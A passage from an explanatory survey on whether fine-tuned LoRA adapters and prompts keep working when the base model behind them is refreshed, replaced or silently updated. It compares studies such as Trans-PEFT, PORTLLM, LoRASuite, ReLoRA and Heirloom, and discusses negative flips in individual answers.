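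A further experiment supports the focus on feed-forward parts. When Gu and colleagues disturbed the attention parts instead, adapters for DeepSeek's models transferred about as badly as ordinary ones. Disturbing both worked less well than disturbing only the feed-forward parts. The comparison of internal numbers is weaker evidence, because it found the same differences in feed-forward parts on programming tasks, where ordinary LoRA adapters scored higher after the Qwen and InternLM updates. A rearranged feed-forward part evidently doesn't always harm an adapter's scores.

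Gu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an update can change an adapter's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In simplified notation, where θ is the feed-forward part of the adapter trained on the old base and θ′ is the best one for the new base, the change is at most

**Lρ + 2β‖θ − θ′‖ + C(pᵢ + p_c)**

Here ρ is an upper limit on how far the feed-forward weights moved, L and β describe how sensitive the loss is to changes in the base and the adapter, and C is a constant. The first term depends on the size of the update, which the adapter's developer can't control. The third comes from the disturbance itself, so it grows with more masking and dropping. Any benefit must therefore come from the middle term. The theorem doesn't prove that Trans-PEFT makes this term smaller, so that claim depends on the experiments.

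The proof also assumes that the attention weights hardly change and that the loss splits into separate attention and feed-forward parts. The second assumption is hard to accept literally, because the feed-forward part takes the attention part's output as its input. The limit also grows with ρ, so it guarantees very little for a large update.

The method is attractive in practice because it adds no noticeable computing time to training. Training one adapter in these experiments took 14 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and Gu and colleagues estimate that retraining thousands of customers' adapters after an update could take about 20,000 such hours. But a developer has to use the method before the update arrives, because it doesn't help an adapter already trained in the ordinary way.

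The developer must also choose how often to mask and drop. The best dropping rate in the reasoning tests was 0.2, and higher rates made the adapters worse. Gu and colleagues found this by measuring performance on the new base, which a developer training an adapter for a future update can't do because that base doesn't exist yet. Their settings are a reasonable starting point, but the best ones for another update might differ.

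### Old adapters that kept working

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They argue that users can simply add their old adapter, which they call a model patch, to the updated base and skip retraining. To imitate an update, they took Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and trained it further on OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. They trained small LoRA adapters for seven tasks on the original model and moved them across unchanged. The accuracies, again in per cent, were:

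| Test | New base, no adapter | Old adapter, old base | Old adapter, new base | New adapter, new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BoolQ** | 87.46 | 91.01 | 90.24 | 90.67 |
| **SST-2** | 82.91 | 95.99 | 96.10 | 96.22 |
| **MRPC** | 74.75 | 89.46 | 88.73 | 89.20 |
| **RTE** | 75.09 | 87.73 | 89.17 | 89.89 |
| **WinoGrande** | 75.06 | 85.95 | 85.01 | 86.05 |
| **WNLI** | 57.72 | 83.11 | 83.10 | 82.08 |
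| **GSM8K** | 15.16 | 34.04 | 41.32 | 34.95 |

No score fell by as much as one point. On GSM8K, the old adapter scored higher on the new base than on its original base, and higher than a newly trained adapter. The adapters still improved the new base, as shown by comparison with the first column, which gives its scores without an adapter. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the old adapter added 13.2 points to the new base's score and a new adapter added 13.3.

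Both studies used BoolQ and GSM8K, so the choice of test can't fully explain why their results differ. On BoolQ, one old adapter's score fell from 73.1% to 18.1%, while the other's fell only from 91.01% to 90.24%.

Khan and colleagues attribute their success to the small size of what the old adapter misses. The best adapted version of the new base would be the new base plus a new adapter. This equals the new base plus the old adapter plus a remainder R, which is the new adapter minus the old one. If R is negligible, the old adapter is good enough. On four of the tasks, they found that the new base plus the old adapter was on average 136 times as large as R by one common measure of a matrix's size, and 66 times as large by another.

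R is small compared with the main part, but the main part contains the entire base model, and almost any adapter is small next to that. The old adapter is probably negligible by the same standard, yet it raised accuracy on SST-2 by 13 points. A better test would compare R with the adapter. In the two-unit model, the old adapter adds 1 to the first weight and the right new one adds 1 to the second, so R is larger than either adapter. R's small size relative to the main part therefore doesn't explain why the old adapters worked, and gives no assurance that they will work after a different update.

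The nature of the update is a more convincing explanation. Khan and colleagues produced most of their updates by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter and adding it to the base, which limits what can change. They also trained for four passes through a single dataset, whereas Qwen2.5 was a commercial developer's new version of its model. They tested three other base models and three other datasets, and they report that old adapters also worked after training that changed all of the weights. So the low rank of the update can't be the only reason, and the modest amount of training may matter more.

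### How far can a base model move?

If the amount of further training explains the difference between the two studies, adapters should do well on a base that has changed little and badly on one that has changed a lot. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) offers some evidence of this from a different kind of test, with adapters that help a model follow a longer chain of steps through a short program. The experiment moved an adapter trained on a base model to descendants of that model that had been trained further, and measured how much each descendant's weights had changed. Descendants with weights close to the original kept the adapter's benefit, while larger changes could reduce it substantially. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that any particular kind of further training caused the loss, partly because every descendant had to use the same adapter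 and the same answer format.

The same paper suggests that the best place to attach an adapter can also change. Adapters were trained separately on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. An adapter at layer 12 let the model follow programs 3.3 lines longer when the model had been trained on about 84 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 8.2 lines longer at 336 billion, and 21.5 lines longer in the finished version. An adapter stays at the layer where its developer put it, even if further training moves the relevant computation to another layer.

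Distance can't explain everything, though. The two versions of the two-unit model behave identically although all four of their weights differ, so the distance can be large even when the base's ordinary users would notice no change. A small change to certain weights could presumably do a lot of damage to one adapter and none to another.

How well an old adapter works also depends on the kind of training the base model has since received. *ReLoRA* describes a preliminary experiment in which LLaMA3.1-8B was trained further on different datasets. Old adapters did well on some of the resulting models and badly on others. Gu and colleagues tested two specialised successors of DeepSeek-7B. Ordinary programming adapters transferred about as well as Trans-PEFT ones to the version with extra training in code, but ordinary mathematics adapters became nearly unusable on the version with extra training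 in mathematics.

That last result may seem odd, since an adapter for mathematics should benefit from a base that is better at mathematics. The double correction described earlier could be one reason, because a base and an adapter trained for the same purpose may both correct the same weakness. But that doesn't explain why programming adapters didn't have the same problem. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the mathematical tasks, which is plausible but hard to test with only two successors of one model.

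The same update can also raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others, as Gu and colleagues found with programming and arithmetic. An adapter's owner therefore can't rely on a general statement that an update is compatible, even if it's true of most adapters. If two customers of the same provider have adapters of the same size on the same base, an update may improve one adapter and make the other worse.

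Nearly all of these studies report only total scores, which may make direct transfer look safer than it is. In *Heirloom*'s Qwen3-4B refresh, the share of right answers that turned wrong was far larger than the loss in total accuracy.

### When the old adapter no longer fits

All of the updates so far were refreshes. On a new generation, with its different layers or vocabulary, an old adapter usually can't load at all. Chen and colleagues compare the configurations of several models that phones could run:

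| Update | Layers | Vocabulary (tokens) | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507** | 36, unchanged | 151,936, unchanged | Refresh |
| **Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B** | 28 to 24 | 151,936 to 248,320 | New generation |
| **Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B** | 36 to 32 | 151,936 to 248,320 | New generation |
| **Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini** | 32, unchanged | 32,064 to 200,064 | New generation |

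An adapter for Qwen3-1.7B contains corrections for 28 layers, but Qwen3.5-2B has only 24. Of those 24, 18 use a different form of attention and lack the matrices that the old corrections were made for. Anyone who tries to load the full adapter will immediately see that it fails.

The version number doesn't show whether an update is a refresh or a new generation. Qwen2.5-7B was a refresh of Qwen2-7B, so an old adapter loads but may get half of its arithmetic wrong without raising an error. Qwen3.5 was a new generation, although the step from Qwen3 sounds no bigger. A developer has to compare the configurations to find out which kind of update it is, and if they match, loading without an error doesn't show that the adapter still works correctly.

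Sometimes only part of an old adapter fits the new base model. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has the same number of layers and the same width as Phi-3.5-mini, but its attention is organised differently. Three kinds of matrix in each layer kept their shape. Chen and colleagues took adapters trained to choose one of 15 tags for a film and copied only the parts that matched these matrices. With those parts added, only 107 of the new base's 2,555 predictions differed from those it made with no adapter, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The new base was 16.8 points better with an adapter trained for it on other people's films.

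So in this case the surviving parts were nearly useless. If a program skipped the matrices that didn't fit and loaded the rest, instead of stopping with an error, the break could be silent. The owner might believe that the adapter was working, even though the answers would come almost entirely from the general model.

A model trained from scratch is the hardest case, whatever its dimensions. Its training starts from different random numbers, so there's no reason to expect information to be at the same position in the new model as in the old one. This is the two-unit swap on a much larger scale, with the contents of the units changed as well. Gu and colleagues consider it infeasible to move an adapter's weights between such models, and say that Trans-PEFT can't do it for an update like the one from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3. The architecture often changes too, in which case the adapter's owner at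 least gets an error. But if every matrix stayed the same size, the old adapter would load normally and apply its corrections to numbers with unrelated meanings.

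## Does refitting a fine-tuned model to the new base restore its tested behaviour?

If an adapter no longer fits the new base, its owner can retrain it on that base, convert its weights, or train a new adapter to imitate the old model. The better methods restore the old accuracy or come close, but the refitted model still gets many cases wrong that the old one got right.

### Retraining on the new base

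The obvious remedy is to train a new adapter on the new base with the old examples. In an early study of how this affects individual answers, Echterhoff and colleagues examined four updates to small open-weight models. For each task, they trained a LoRA adapter on both the old and the new version, using the same procedure. Because they retrained every adapter, their figures show how much breakage remains after the standard remedy. The figures don't measure what happens when old adapters run on new bases, although the abstract can easily be read that way because it says that adapters "experience negative flips" when base models are updated.

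In the table, the number before each arrow is the negative flip rate after ordinary retraining, as a percentage of all test cases. The number after it is the rate with an extra training stage, explained below.

| Update | HellaSwag | PIQA | GSM8K | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1 to Llama 2** | 10.3 → 6.1 | 11.6 → 7.6 | 8.5 → 7.6 | 49.0 → 41.2 |
| **Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5** | 10.5 → 6.4 | 9.9 → 7.0 | 11.6 → 10.6 | 49.7 → 38.7 |
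| **Phi 1 to Phi 1.5** | 2.5 → 2.3 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 32.6 → 26.9 |
| **Phi 1.5 to Phi 2** | 3.1 → 3.3 | 6.2 → 6.1 | 5.9 → 4.2 | 54.7 → 39.7 |

In PIQA, a model picks the more plausible of two ways to do a physical task. In SAMSum, it summarises chat conversations, and a flip is any summary that scores lower than the old model's. Flip rates near 50% on SAMSum are less alarming than they look, because two equally good models would each score lower than the other on about half the conversations.

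The results in the other columns are harder to dismiss. After the Llama update, accuracy on HellaSwag rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet a tenth of all cases went from right to wrong. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 33.1%, but the new model failed on more than a third of the problems the old one had solved.

Some of this would probably happen without any update. Yan and colleagues found a rate of about 5% between two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. The tables in Echterhoff and colleagues don't include a similar comparison for an unchanged base.

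Retraining also takes more than rerunning the old training script. In an experiment with adapters that tag films, Chen and colleagues first retrained on three new bases with the original settings and labels. The retrained models were 2.3, 5.1 and 2.7 points less accurate than the old ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, seems to have caused the loss. When the team retrained with lower rates, chosen on validation data, the models were 2.4, 2.3 and 0.1 points more accurate than the old ones. A developer who reused the old script might have blamed the new base for the loss.

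### Imitating two models, token by token

To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues added a training stage that they call MUSCLE. It produces a "compatibility adapter", which starts as a copy of the retrained adapter and goes through the task's training examples again. At each token of the right answer, the training program checks which token the compatibility adapter currently ranks highest:

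- If that token is right, training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the retrained new model.
- If it is wrong, training pulls them towards those of the old model.

Suppose the right category for a claim is "storm" and the adapter ranks "water" highest. Training then moves the adapter towards the old model's probabilities, so it learns the right answer if the old model favoured "storm" and the old mistake if the old model favoured "flood". Learning the old mistake is deliberate, because users may already know how to cope with it.

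Negative flips fell most on HellaSwag after the Llama update, by about 40%. The method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate, and it slightly increased the flips on HellaSwag after the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Imitating an old model works poorly when that model is much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, and imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by 3 points while hardly changing the flip rate.

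The 40% figure may partly reflect better overall accuracy, which rose from 72.9% to 79.5% on HellaSwag, since a model with fewer wrong answers will usually have fewer negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues compared several imitation rules with one another, but not with the same amount of further ordinary training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from imitating the old model. The choice of rule did matter. On PIQA after the Llama update, their rule cut flips by 34%, compared with 26% for always imitating the old model and 20% for imitating it only where it was right.

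### Converting the old weights

Retraining needs the old examples, often thousands of them. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASuite*, tried to get by with about a hundred by converting the old adapter's weights to the new model's dimensions. The models in each of their pairs share an architecture in the sense that their configuration files name the same one, but they can differ in vocabulary, width, number of layers and number of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part). The conversion deals with each difference separately:

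- **Width.** Every model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens that both models know work like a bilingual dictionary, from which the method calculates a matrix W_h that translates between the old width and the new one.
- **Layers.** The method runs the same texts through both models and compares, for every old and new layer, which texts produce similar activations. It then pairs the layers, in order, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The comparison ignores the order of the hidden units, so the two versions of the two-unit model, whose units had swapped places, would count as identical.
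- **Heads.** Two products of a head's weight matrices describe which tokens it connects and what information it passes on. The method compares these products and pairs the heads with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of assigning workers to jobs.

For each pair of heads, the method then calculates the new correction from the old one:

**ΔW_new = W_hᵀ · ΔW_old · W_oldᵀ · W_h · W_new**

Here ΔW_old is the old adapter's BA for that head, W_old and W_new are the two models' own weights, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The method then splits the result into small matrices A and B again, and a short round of training follows.

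The average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, for two of the pairs, were:

| | MiniCPM-S-1B to MiniCPM-2B | Yi-6B to Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| **New base, no adapter** | 23.9 | 65.9 |
| **Converted adapter, no training** | 24.0 | 73.1 |
| **Fresh adapter, 100 examples** | 22.8 | 69.3 |
| **Converted adapter, 100 examples** | 43.8 | 74.8 |
| **Fresh adapter, 10,000 examples** | 42.4 | 76.3 |

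On MiniCPM, the converted adapter beat full retraining by 1.4 points after it was trained on 100 examples. On a pair of Qwen models, the margin was 6.6 points. The method also took 78% less time than full retraining, although much of that saving must come from using a hundredth of the examples.

It's less certain that the old adapter explains the result on MiniCPM. Before the extra training, the converted adapter scored the same as the bare base. The fresh adapter trained on 100 examples may also have been held back by its learning rate. Li and colleagues' listed settings for ordinary LoRA training on mathematics raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, but three passes through 100 examples in batches of 16 take only 21 steps. If those settings applied to the small runs, the fresh adapter's learning rate never exceeded about a fifth of its intended maximum, while the converted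 adapter started at a rate some sixteen times higher. A fresh adapter trained with the converted adapter's settings might have done much better.

The Yi results are better evidence for the conversion itself. The converted adapter added 7 points in mathematics with no further training, and raised the average on eight everyday reasoning tests from 56.8% to 74.3%, compared with 83.1% for full retraining. But the two Yi models were an easy case because they have the same width, vocabulary size and number of heads, and differ mainly in their number of layers. With the small Pythia models, the converted adapter reached only 9.5% in mathematics after training on 1,000 examples, compared with 22.5% for full retraining.

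### Why the conversion failed on Phi

Chen and colleagues tried the same conversion on film-tagging adapters for Phi-3.5-mini, moving them to Phi-4-mini. The old models had tagged 57.0% of the films correctly. The new base tagged 26.3% correctly without an adapter and 8.9% with a converted one, so using the converted adapter was worse than using none.

Chen and colleagues used LoRASuite's conversion method, but its code doesn't support this pair of models, so they wrote their own version from the published equations. Li and colleagues give no separate rule for corrections to the feed-forward parts, so Chen and colleagues had to decide how to convert those themselves. The two models were also hard to match. Phi-4-mini has fewer attention heads, which left a quarter of the old heads without a counterpart, and the matrix that translated between the two vocabularies fitted poorly.

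The main cause, however, seems to be the formula. Chen and colleagues tested it by converting an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-3.5-mini itself, which should change nothing. Accuracy fell by 25.8 points for the user they tried. To see why, suppose the base has a single weight of 3 and the adapter adds a correction of 1. The formula multiplies the correction by the old weight and then by the new one, giving 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Dividing by the old weight instead would give 1 × ⅓ × 3 = 1, the original correction. When Chen and colleagues replaced the transposed matrices with the matrix equivalent of division, and left the feed-forward dimensions alone, the self-conversion changed only one prediction.

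On the real upgrade, the formula enlarged the attention corrections in the first layer by a factor of 610 on average. In a model with small weights, it would shrink them. With a weight of 0.1, for example, the correction of 1 becomes 0.01. That might be why the converted MiniCPM adapter made so little difference before training, though this is a guess.

Further training didn't fix the Phi adapters. With up to 100 labelled films they reached 26.2%, compared with 47.6% for a fresh adapter given the same training and 57.7% for one that started from other people's film tags. Chen and colleagues report the corrected formula only for the self-conversion, so it may or may not work between two different models.

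### Starting from the old adapter

After a refresh the old adapter still has the right dimensions, so a developer can use it as the starting point for retraining. *ReLoRA* refines this idea. It mixes the old adapter with a compressed form of the base model's own change:

**starting point = α × (change in the base) + β × (old adapter)**

The new base already contains its own change, so α adds part of it a second time. An automatic search tries about 20 pairs of values for α and β on a small validation set and keeps the best pair. The best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.7. The best values of β were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old correction worked better when enlarged. Training then begins with a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the method later relaxes this penalty.

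On six tasks with LLaMA3.1-8B, the full method for refitting old adapters averaged 89.9% accuracy, against 88.8% for adapters trained from scratch. The whole process took 5,437 minutes instead of 12,628, making it about 2.3 times as fast. Most of the speedup came from reusing the old adapter, since training normally from the unmodified adapter was 1.9 times as fast as training from scratch and reached 89.2% accuracy.

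The paper's headline figure, that adapters reached a target accuracy up to 8.9 times sooner, is hard to reconcile with its other timings. The figure comes from a task on which training from scratch supposedly took 255,328 seconds (about 71 hours) to reach the target. But the paper lists the complete training run for that task as 2,791 minutes, which is less than 47 hours.

These tests simulated every update by adding a rank-64 adapter to the base, much as Khan and colleagues did when they found that old adapters kept working. A commercial refresh may be more disruptive. When Chen and colleagues retrained with labelled data after the refresh of Qwen3-4B, starting from the old adapter gave a score 1.0 point lower than starting from an adapter trained on other people's data. So starting from the old adapter helps after some refreshes and slightly hurts after others.

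An adapter's developer can also prepare for a new base in advance. Trans-PEFT does this by disturbing the feed-forward parts during the original training. Chen and colleagues group it with CAR-LoRA (2026), which trains adapters to tolerate changes to the base, such as compression. Neither method helps someone who already has an ordinary adapter when the update arrives.

### Learning from the old model's answers

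Chen and colleagues designed their own method, Heirloom, for someone who still has the old model but no longer has the labels needed to retrain it. Their example is a model on a phone that has learned how the phone's owner tags films. The phone may still have the film descriptions, but the app has discarded the tags the owner chose, so ordinary retraining is impossible.

The old personal model can supply substitutes. This is distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an old model's outputs:

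1. The phone loads the old base with the personal adapter, and runs it on up to 128 stored film descriptions.
2. For each description it saves the probability that the old model gives to each of 15 tags. For 128 films this takes up less than 4 kilobytes.
3. It removes the old base from memory and loads the new one, together with a general film-tagging adapter from the phone's vendor.
4. It trains that adapter until its 15 probabilities for each film are close to the saved ones.

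The two models exchange only tag probabilities, so their layers and vocabularies don't have to match. They also never have to be in memory at the same time, which matters on a phone.

The film-tagging test used the records of 19 people from a public dataset, with between 92 and 251 films each. It covered three new generations and a refresh. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with negative flips in brackets as a share of the answers that the old model got right:

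| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old personal model** | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| **New base, vendor's adapter** | 38.9 (47) | 46.7 (38) | 43.3 (38) | 44.5 (37) |
| **Old adapter, copied** | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits only in part | 51.6 (23) |
| **Retraining with labels** | 56.7 (21) | 61.2 (15) | 57.2 (17) | 58.3 (17) |
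| **Distillation, stored films** | 56.2 (14) | 59.5 (15) | 56.7 (13) | 58.1 (13) |

Starting over with the vendor's adapter lowered scores by 12 to 15 points. Distillation recovered that loss to within a point and stayed within 1.7 points of retraining with labels. UpgradeBench (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which follows specialised models through successive generations of Qwen, similarly found that relabelling stored inputs can come close to retraining with the original labels.

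This works only if the personal model is the teacher. When Chen and colleagues instead used probabilities from the old base with the vendor's adapter, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's. Saving only the old model's most probable tag for each film, rather than the full set of probabilities, lost another 1.8 to 3.3 points, presumably because it hides when the old model gave two tags similar probabilities.

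If the phone has kept no films, it can use film descriptions from the vendor or generate some with the new base. With these descriptions, accuracy fell by a further 1.5 to 3.1 points on the three new generations. This is still far better than starting afresh, but the old model's predictions are less confident for films it never trained on.

### Ratings, headlines and the battery

Film tagging is a favourable test for distillation, because 128 stored descriptions covered the whole training history of 16 of the 19 people. Chen and colleagues also tested predicting the star ratings people give with their product reviews, using 100 people with 450 training reviews each. After the update from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, distillation from 128 reviews per person gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the old models and 75.1% for retraining with every label. Two-thirds of the people got a less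 accurate model than their old one. Distillation from all 450 reviews reached 74.5%, so keeping too few inputs lowered accuracy more than losing the labels did.

The gap was wider for writing news headlines in a person's own style. ROUGE-L scores a headline from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the one the person wrote. On the larger Qwen update, distillation raised the ROUGE-L score from 13.4 to 13.6, while retraining with the original headlines reached 14.6. On the smaller update, distillation lowered the score slightly, from 12.7 to 12.3, while retraining reached 13.1. A headline from the old model is one example of what it might have written, and gives less information than a full set of probabilities would.

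On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving a typical film-tagging adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery, which would fit into a night's charging. Retraining with labels took 10 minutes and about 5% of the battery, mainly because it needed two passes through the films instead of eight. With no stored films, four passes through 512 public descriptions took about two hours and an estimated 60% of the battery.

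These are promising results for a single update. But the dataset had no usable dates, so the test films were chosen at random from each person's history rather than from their later choices. The tests also don't show what happens after several updates in a row, when each new adapter imitates one that was itself an imitation. Small errors could accumulate, and without labels there would be little to correct them.

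### The same score with different answers

In the first column of the film-tagging table, retraining raised accuracy from 54.3% to 56.7%, but the retrained model mistagged 21% of the films the old model had tagged correctly. Out of 100 films, roughly 11 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Distillation ended half a point lower than retraining, with about 8 films going from right to wrong and 9 or 10 from wrong to right.

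The difference arises because the two methods fit the adapter to different answers. Retraining uses the correct answers, without information about which ones the old model got right. Distillation uses the old model's answers, including the wrong ones, so it preserves more of the old model's successes and more of its mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues aim for something in between by using the old model only where the new adapter is wrong.

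Whether retraining or distillation is better depends on why the owner wants the old behaviour back. If staff have learned which claims the insurer's sorter handles badly and check those by hand, a sorter with the same weaknesses is safer than a slightly better one with new weaknesses. If nobody relies on the old pattern of errors, retraining is better because it can correct them. The case for retraining is stronger in the second column, where it was 1.7 points more accurate than distillation and broke the same share of right answers.

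None of these methods brought the flips near zero. Some of the remaining flips come from the ordinary randomness of training. When Chen and colleagues ran the same retraining twice on the Qwen updates, a person's accuracy in a single test differed by two to three points on average between the two runs. A refitted adapter is therefore a new model, and its predecessor's test results are weak evidence of which particular cases it will get right.

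### What the owner has to keep

The methods need different things from the past, and an owner who has thrown one of them away loses some of the options:

| Method | Labelled examples | What it needs from the old system | Which updates it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary retraining** | The full training set | Nothing | Any |
| **Imitating both models, token by token** | The full training set | The old model, running during training | Those that keep the tokenizer |
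| **Converting the weights** | About 100, in the best cases | The adapter and the old base's weights | Those that keep the general architecture |
| **Retraining from the old adapter** | The full training set | The adapter and, for ReLoRA, the old base's weights | Refreshes |
| **Distillation from stored inputs** | None | The old model, until it has answered | New generations and refreshes |

The old model is the easiest of these to lose, at least for a customer whose fine-tuned model runs on a provider's servers. The insurer in the earlier example, whose sorter was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, could have run several thousand stored claims through it before October 23 and saved the answers. It could then have used those answers to train a replacement on another base, even if the original labels were gone. If it hadn't saved the answers by then, it would have needed the labels.

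Whichever method the owner uses, they have to keep some cases out of training for testing. Chen and colleagues show that part of this testing can be done without labels. Heirloom can set aside a fifth of the stored inputs and choose the training length that brings the new adapter closest to the old model on them. But this measures agreement with the old model, which may itself be wrong. With only the old sorter's answers, the insurer could count how many claims had changed category, but somebody would have to read those claims to find out which changes were mistakes.

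## Do prompts and applications break when a provider changes the model behind a name?

Sending a prompt to an alias is the closest AI counterpart to delegation. The provider's servers look up which weights the alias stands for at each request, much as JavaScript looked up `yearlyPay` on `employee` at each call, so the model that answers can change from one request to the next.

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programs that use language models, includes specifying a model only by an alias. But a snapshot name also refers to weights on the provider's servers, so it is safer only because the provider has promised not to change the model behind it.

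The model behind an alias can change often. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A developer using that name would have had to retest ten times, even without changing any code. All nine providers in their survey offered versioned names of some kind, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

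### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early test of what happens when the model behind a name changes. The researchers sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Because they compared dated snapshots, their figures show what would happen to an application if OpenAI moved its alias from the March version to the June one.

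In one task the models had to say whether a number was prime, after thinking step by step. In another they had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. (For 13, this gives 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1.) The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
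|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prime or not** | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| **Counting happy numbers** | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |

GPT-4's replies to the prime questions also shrank, from an average of 638 characters to about 4. Asked about 17077, the March version checked possible divisors and correctly concluded that the number is prime. The June version replied "No", despite the same request for steps.

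Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. The study's own figures largely support them. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. The March version scored 84% when the prompt asked for steps but only 59.6% when it didn't. Its higher score therefore depended on writing out the steps, which the June version had stopped doing.

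The distinction is little help to someone with a working prompt, though. The prompt relied on the words "step by step" to make the model write out its steps, much as `CountingBag` relied on `addAll` calling `add`, and the words stopped having that effect. A new prompt might have brought the steps back, but an application that kept the old one would have given wrong answers about primes without raising an error.

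Random variation explains little of this change. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed, as did 77.2% of GPT-3.5's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, asking one version twice produced different answers only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

### Moving the same prompt to a newer model

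Those models were retired long ago, but newer ones show the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested prompts that grade search results. The model reads a query and a passage and grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. Human assessors have already graded the same passages. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for the grade directly, with some guidance on how to reach it. Another, EXAM, uses a list of questions that a good passage should answer. The model rates how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the grade.

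Yu and colleagues kept both prompts fixed, including EXAM's questions, and changed only the model. The table gives the percentage of passages that received exactly the human grade in the 2019 test set, with each family's versions in order of release:

| Versions | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT mini** 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | 55.8 → 45.8 → 35.6 → 35.1 | 39.0 → 37.2 → 45.1 → 44.5 |
| **Gemini Flash** 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 42.7 → 47.6 → 48.3 → 45.0 → 46.7 | 44.8 → 52.2 → 49.8 → 52.6 → 52.3 |
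| **Gemini Flash Lite** 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 | 45.1 → 46.8 → 54.1 | 44.6 → 52.1 → 52.7 |
| **Qwen** 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 26.9 → 45.9 → 58.1 → 42.8 → 36.1 | 39.9 → 39.8 → 47.9 → 15.2 → 56.4 |

Only Flash Lite improved at every step with both prompts. Between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, UMBRELA lost 20 points while EXAM gained 6, so two teams using different prompts could have reached opposite conclusions about the new model.

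Some of these losses are again changes in behaviour more than in ability. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, UMBRELA's exact agreement with the human grades fell by 15 points, but its correlation with them rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547. The newer model apparently ranked the passages about as well but used the scale differently. A search engine that only sorts by grade might hardly be affected, but one that discards everything below a 2 could start to discard the wrong passages. The collapse of EXAM on Qwen3 is harder to dismiss, since its grades were off by an average of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3.

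Rising totals also hid negative flips. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was clearly better than 3.1 with UMBRELA, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 test, and the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 points. Noise therefore doesn't explain the changed totals, although single grades can vary between runs while the total stays the same.

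Flips are common in programming and arithmetic too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the HumanEval programming problems that counted. Each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which is at least 8%.

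In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a teacher has 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right weekly total, $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting 5 classes for all the weekdays together instead of 5 a day. An accounting program would accept either figure. Sheng and Lu also found that the flips overlapped only partly, if at all, with the cases in which the old model had been unsure, and the connection grew weaker as the tasks got harder. A developer therefore can't predict from the old model's confidence alone which cases an update will break.

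### What goes wrong in a whole application

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe having to move a search product at their company, Tursio, off GPT-4-32k because OpenAI was retiring the model. The product turns plain questions into database queries. With unchanged prompts, it passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

The 100% baseline is slightly unfair. The developers had presumably adjusted the prompts until every test passed on the old model, so a different model could only match that or do worse. But a loss of two or three per cent may matter more than it seems, because Tursio makes 33 calls to a model for an average question. If one call in a hundred went wrong, independently of the rest, 28% of questions would involve at least one bad call.

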